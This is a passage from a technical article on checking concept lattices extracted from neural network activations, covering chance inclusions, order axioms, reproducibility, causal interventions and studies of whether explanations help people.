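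Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's answers, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. One of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because it lets each feature direction move until its cosine with the random starting direction is 0.8. That leaves room for a cosine of 0.6 with some meaningful direction, which is a strong resemblance in 2,304 dimensions. Baselines with completely frozen directions are a cleaner control.

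### Inclusions that arise by chance

Even unrelated attributes can look ordered in a small table. Suppose each object has attribute A with probability p and attribute B with probability q, independently. An object breaks the rule "everything with A has B" if it has A but lacks B, which has probability p(1 − q). The rule appears in a table of n objects if none of them breaks it, so the chance of a false inclusion is

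(1 − p(1 − q))ⁿ

| Objects with A | Objects with B | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 54% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 80% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 30% | 98% | 94% | 55% | 0.2% |

Even with a hundred objects, as in the top row, a table with 50 attributes like A and 50 like B will give about five false inclusions among its 2,500 pairs. Rare attributes give many more, because few objects can contradict the inclusion. An SAE feature that fires on 1% of the inputs will seem to fall under many unrelated features unless the table is very large. Attributes that almost every object has will seem to lie above nearly all the others.

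With real data, it is easier to shuffle the crosses within each column and count the inclusions again. This keeps the number of objects with each attribute and destroys only the connections between attributes. (Fixing these numbers changes the odds of an inclusion slightly, from 54% to 47% for columns of ten with exactly three and eight crosses.) Ecologists and graph theorists call this null model analysis, and *Formal Context Generation using Dirichlet Distributions* proposes it for FCA. If a real table had 300 inclusions and its shuffled versions averaged 280, hardly any of the 300 would be worth interpreting.

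### Checking the order

An order based on crosses needs no further check, because containment between extents is always reflexive, antisymmetric and transitive. Graded scores and separate predictions for each pair have no such guarantee. Let s(A, B) be the degree to which A falls under B, and accept the relation when s(A, B) ≥ t. The accepted relations form an order if:

- s(A, A) ≥ t for every concept, a condition that Xiong's inclusion score can't meet at high cut-offs
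- s(A, B) and s(B, A) never both reach t for two different concepts
- s(A, C) ≥ t whenever s(A, B) ≥ t and s(B, C) ≥ t.

The last condition holds at every cut-off exactly when s(A, C) is never below the smaller of s(A, B) and s(B, C). As an invented example, suppose eagle falls under bird to degree 0.8, bird under animal to degree 0.8, and eagle under animal to degree 0.6. The condition holds at a cut-off of 0.5 but fails at 0.7, because only the degree for eagle under animal is below 0.7.

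Sakata and colleagues give examples of broken chains. For the Chinese city of Leping, their method predicted India as the parent and Eastern Asia at the next level, although India isn't in Eastern Asia. For the dolphin, it correctly predicted Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then chose fish instead of mammals. The method fits a separate map for each level, so nothing forces the levels to agree. Adding or deleting relations afterwards could make the chains consistent, but that would only hide the failure.

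### Repeating the procedure

One can measure how much of a lattice survives a change of settings by comparing the inclusions from two runs. If one run gives 200 inclusions, another gives 180, and 150 appear in both, the overlap is 150 of 230 distinct inclusions, or 65%. Shuffled tables again provide the baseline. When the runs use different SAEs, their features have no common names, but the objects are the same, so one can match extents instead.

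SAEs deserve particular suspicion because studies that Korznikov and colleagues cite found them highly sensitive to their random starting values. Even if two SAEs agree with each other, both could miss most of the lattice. In a simulation with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones.

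A lattice can legitimately differ between layers or networks. The weekday circle appears only in certain layers, so a lattice from layer 12 needn't match one from layer 2, and two networks trained from different starting weights may have learned different things. It would be much more worrying if the order disappeared when the threshold was raised slightly or only half the objects were used.

### Two networks with the same answers

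A network can answer questions about a hierarchy correctly even if no one could read the hierarchy from any of its layers. Dürrschnabel, Hanika and Stubbemann (2019) illustrate this in *FCA2VEC* with two networks, each of which takes a set of attributes as input and returns its closure.

The first network, which they take from earlier work by Sebastian Rudolph, has one hidden neuron for each object. For the table of eagle, penguin, bat and dolphin, it works like this:

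1. Each animal's neuron adds −1 for every input attribute that the animal lacks. It outputs 1 if the total is 0, and 0 otherwise.
2. Each output attribute adds −1 for every active animal that lacks it, and switches on if the total is 0.

The input "flies" activates the eagle and the bat, whose only shared attribute is "flies". The hidden layer is the extent, so anyone can read it.

The second network's hidden layer holds a single number. The first half of the network encodes the input as that number, for example by reading the four-digit string for a set of attributes in binary, so that {feathered, mammal} becomes 0101, or 5. The second half decodes the number, looks up the closure and returns it. Every answer is correct, but the hidden layer would hold the same 5 for any table with four columns, so it contains no information about which animals have feathers.

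No one would expect training to produce that network, because its second half needs an arbitrary lookup. The example is still logically decisive, because no test of the two networks' answers could distinguish them. Dürrschnabel and colleagues conclude that a network's hidden layer can be informative only if the functions the network may use are restricted.

Restricting them to linear functions with a constant term is too strict, because such functions can't compute every closure even in the animal table. There, the empty set, {feathered} and {mammal} are their own closures (0000, 0100 and 0001). A linear function with a constant would therefore have to return 0100 + 0001 − 0000 = 0101 for {feathered, mammal}, but the true closure is 1111. So even if every attribute has a perfect direction in some layer, the network needs a nonlinear step to compute closures from those directions.

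Changing the hidden layer distinguishes the two networks. If we switch off the bat's neuron in the first network while the input is "flies", only the eagle remains, and the output becomes {flies, feathered}, as the lattice predicts. The second network has nothing that corresponds to the bat. Raising its hidden number from 5 to 6 changes a question about feathered mammals into one about feathered swimmers.

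### Changing attributes inside a real network

Real networks also contain information that they don't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a classifier trained on activations may detect something that merely correlates with its target, as word frequency does with part of speech. It adds that later layers may ignore the target even if it is present. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by switching off SAE features. Switching off features that mattered to both the classifier and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Switching off those that mattered only to the classifier changed 6%, and switching off random ones changed 1%.

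In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in the middle layers where swapping the activations changed the answer, even though a classifier could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, a classifier could easily recover the count, but swapping the activations had no effect. So the layer that gives the most accurate table is not always the right one for an intervention.

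For hierarchies, the most direct evidence again comes from Sakata and colleagues. To move Paris from France to Germany, for example, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from its hidden vectors, added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now ranked Germany above France. In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits worked 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. In Qwen3-14B, an organism's correct parent could be decoded 80% of the time, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time. A lattice built from that model could therefore look accurate even if the relations it shows have little influence on the model's answers.

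They also tested what happens higher up. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should place it in Western Europe and in Europe. If the edit moves it to China, Eastern Asia and Asia should stay. These are the success rates for places in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Edit | Direct parent changes | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parent in the same region, such as China | 42% | 85% stay | 85% stay |
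| New parent on another continent, such as France | 30% | 56% change | 63% change |

This is encouraging, but in the bottom row the second level changed more often than the direct parent did. In at least 26% of cases, then, the model assigned a place to the new region but not to the new country, so it can't have inferred the region from the country. The direction for "part of France" probably already contains some information about Europe. That would fit a hierarchy in the geometry, but not the step-by-step inheritance that the lattice diagram suggests. The datasets also give each item a single parent, so the experiment can't test a lattice's overlapping concepts.

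Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether models pass properties down from a category to its members. They asked four models questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. They then located the part of the activations that seemed to record whether one thing is a kind of the other, and replaced it with the same part from a different question. If the replacement comes from a related pair, the answer about birds and orchids should change from "no" to "yes".

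At the best position in each model, the swap had the expected effect in 80–85% of cases. This fell to 63–67% for pairs in which judging by similarity would give the wrong answer, such as those involving a member unlike the rest of its category, or a bee, which people judge similar to birds. With a different measure of similarity, the drop was about five points or less. Similarity makes no difference in a concept lattice, but the models seem to use a mixture of category and resemblance, as people do.

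Other interventions test curves by steering activations along them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations from one weekday to another in 50 steps. The most probable answer passed through the days in order along the fitted curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that straight-line steering pushed a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them closer to it. These results support including attributes for runs of neighbouring days, at least near the output, where Wurgaft and colleagues intervened.

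Testing a meet requires changing two attributes together, and none of these experiments does that. One could push an animal's vector towards "flies" and "feathered", separately and then jointly, and query the network each time about a third property that the lattice assigns only to animals with both. If the joint push changes the answer no more than the separate ones do, the meet is in the table but the network probably doesn't use it.

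### Whether the lattice helps people

The last check must be designed carefully, because an explanation can reveal the answer. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) divide the test into three phases. Participants first learn the task and see a general explanation of the model. They then study examples with the model's answers, and finally predict its answers to new examples with no explanation in view. Poché and colleagues used language models as participants, which let them run 24,560 variants with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars, but they don't think this replaces studies with people.

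*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) did test its explanations on people. Explanations based on discovered concepts raised people's accuracy at inferring a model's output from 81% to 98% on beer reviews and from 71% to 87% on news articles. However, participants could see the explanations during the test. A rival method, whose concepts people rated lowest on most tasks, still raised accuracy on beer reviews to 95%, which suggests the explanations were partly revealing the answers.

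People can also prefer a hierarchy that doesn't help them. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) compared flat and hierarchical explanations of a robot's behavior in a group conversation. The flat ones presented the robot's choice of whom to address and what to say as a single decision, and the hierarchical ones presented it as a series of decisions from general to specific. Twenty people made 80 comparisons and chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times and the flat one 23 times. When people had to infer the robot's choice from explanations that hid it, neither kind improved their accuracy. With only 40 predictions for each kind, though, the study would probably have missed any difference of less than about 20 percentage points.

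The robot's hierarchy was a sequence of decisions, not a concept lattice. A study of lattices should give one group the lattice, another the same attributes as a plain list, and a third no explanation. A fourth group with a shuffled lattice would show whether a tidy diagram makes people more confident without making them more accurate. The study should also vary the number of concepts shown. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) did this by comparing explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts.

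The task should match the lattice's intended use. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested explanations that highlight the important parts of an input. Their study involved 1,150 people and found that the usefulness of these explanations varied widely across three real-world scenarios. A safety assessor, for instance, would want to know whether the lattice helps predict the network's mistakes, so the test should include many inputs that the network gets wrong.
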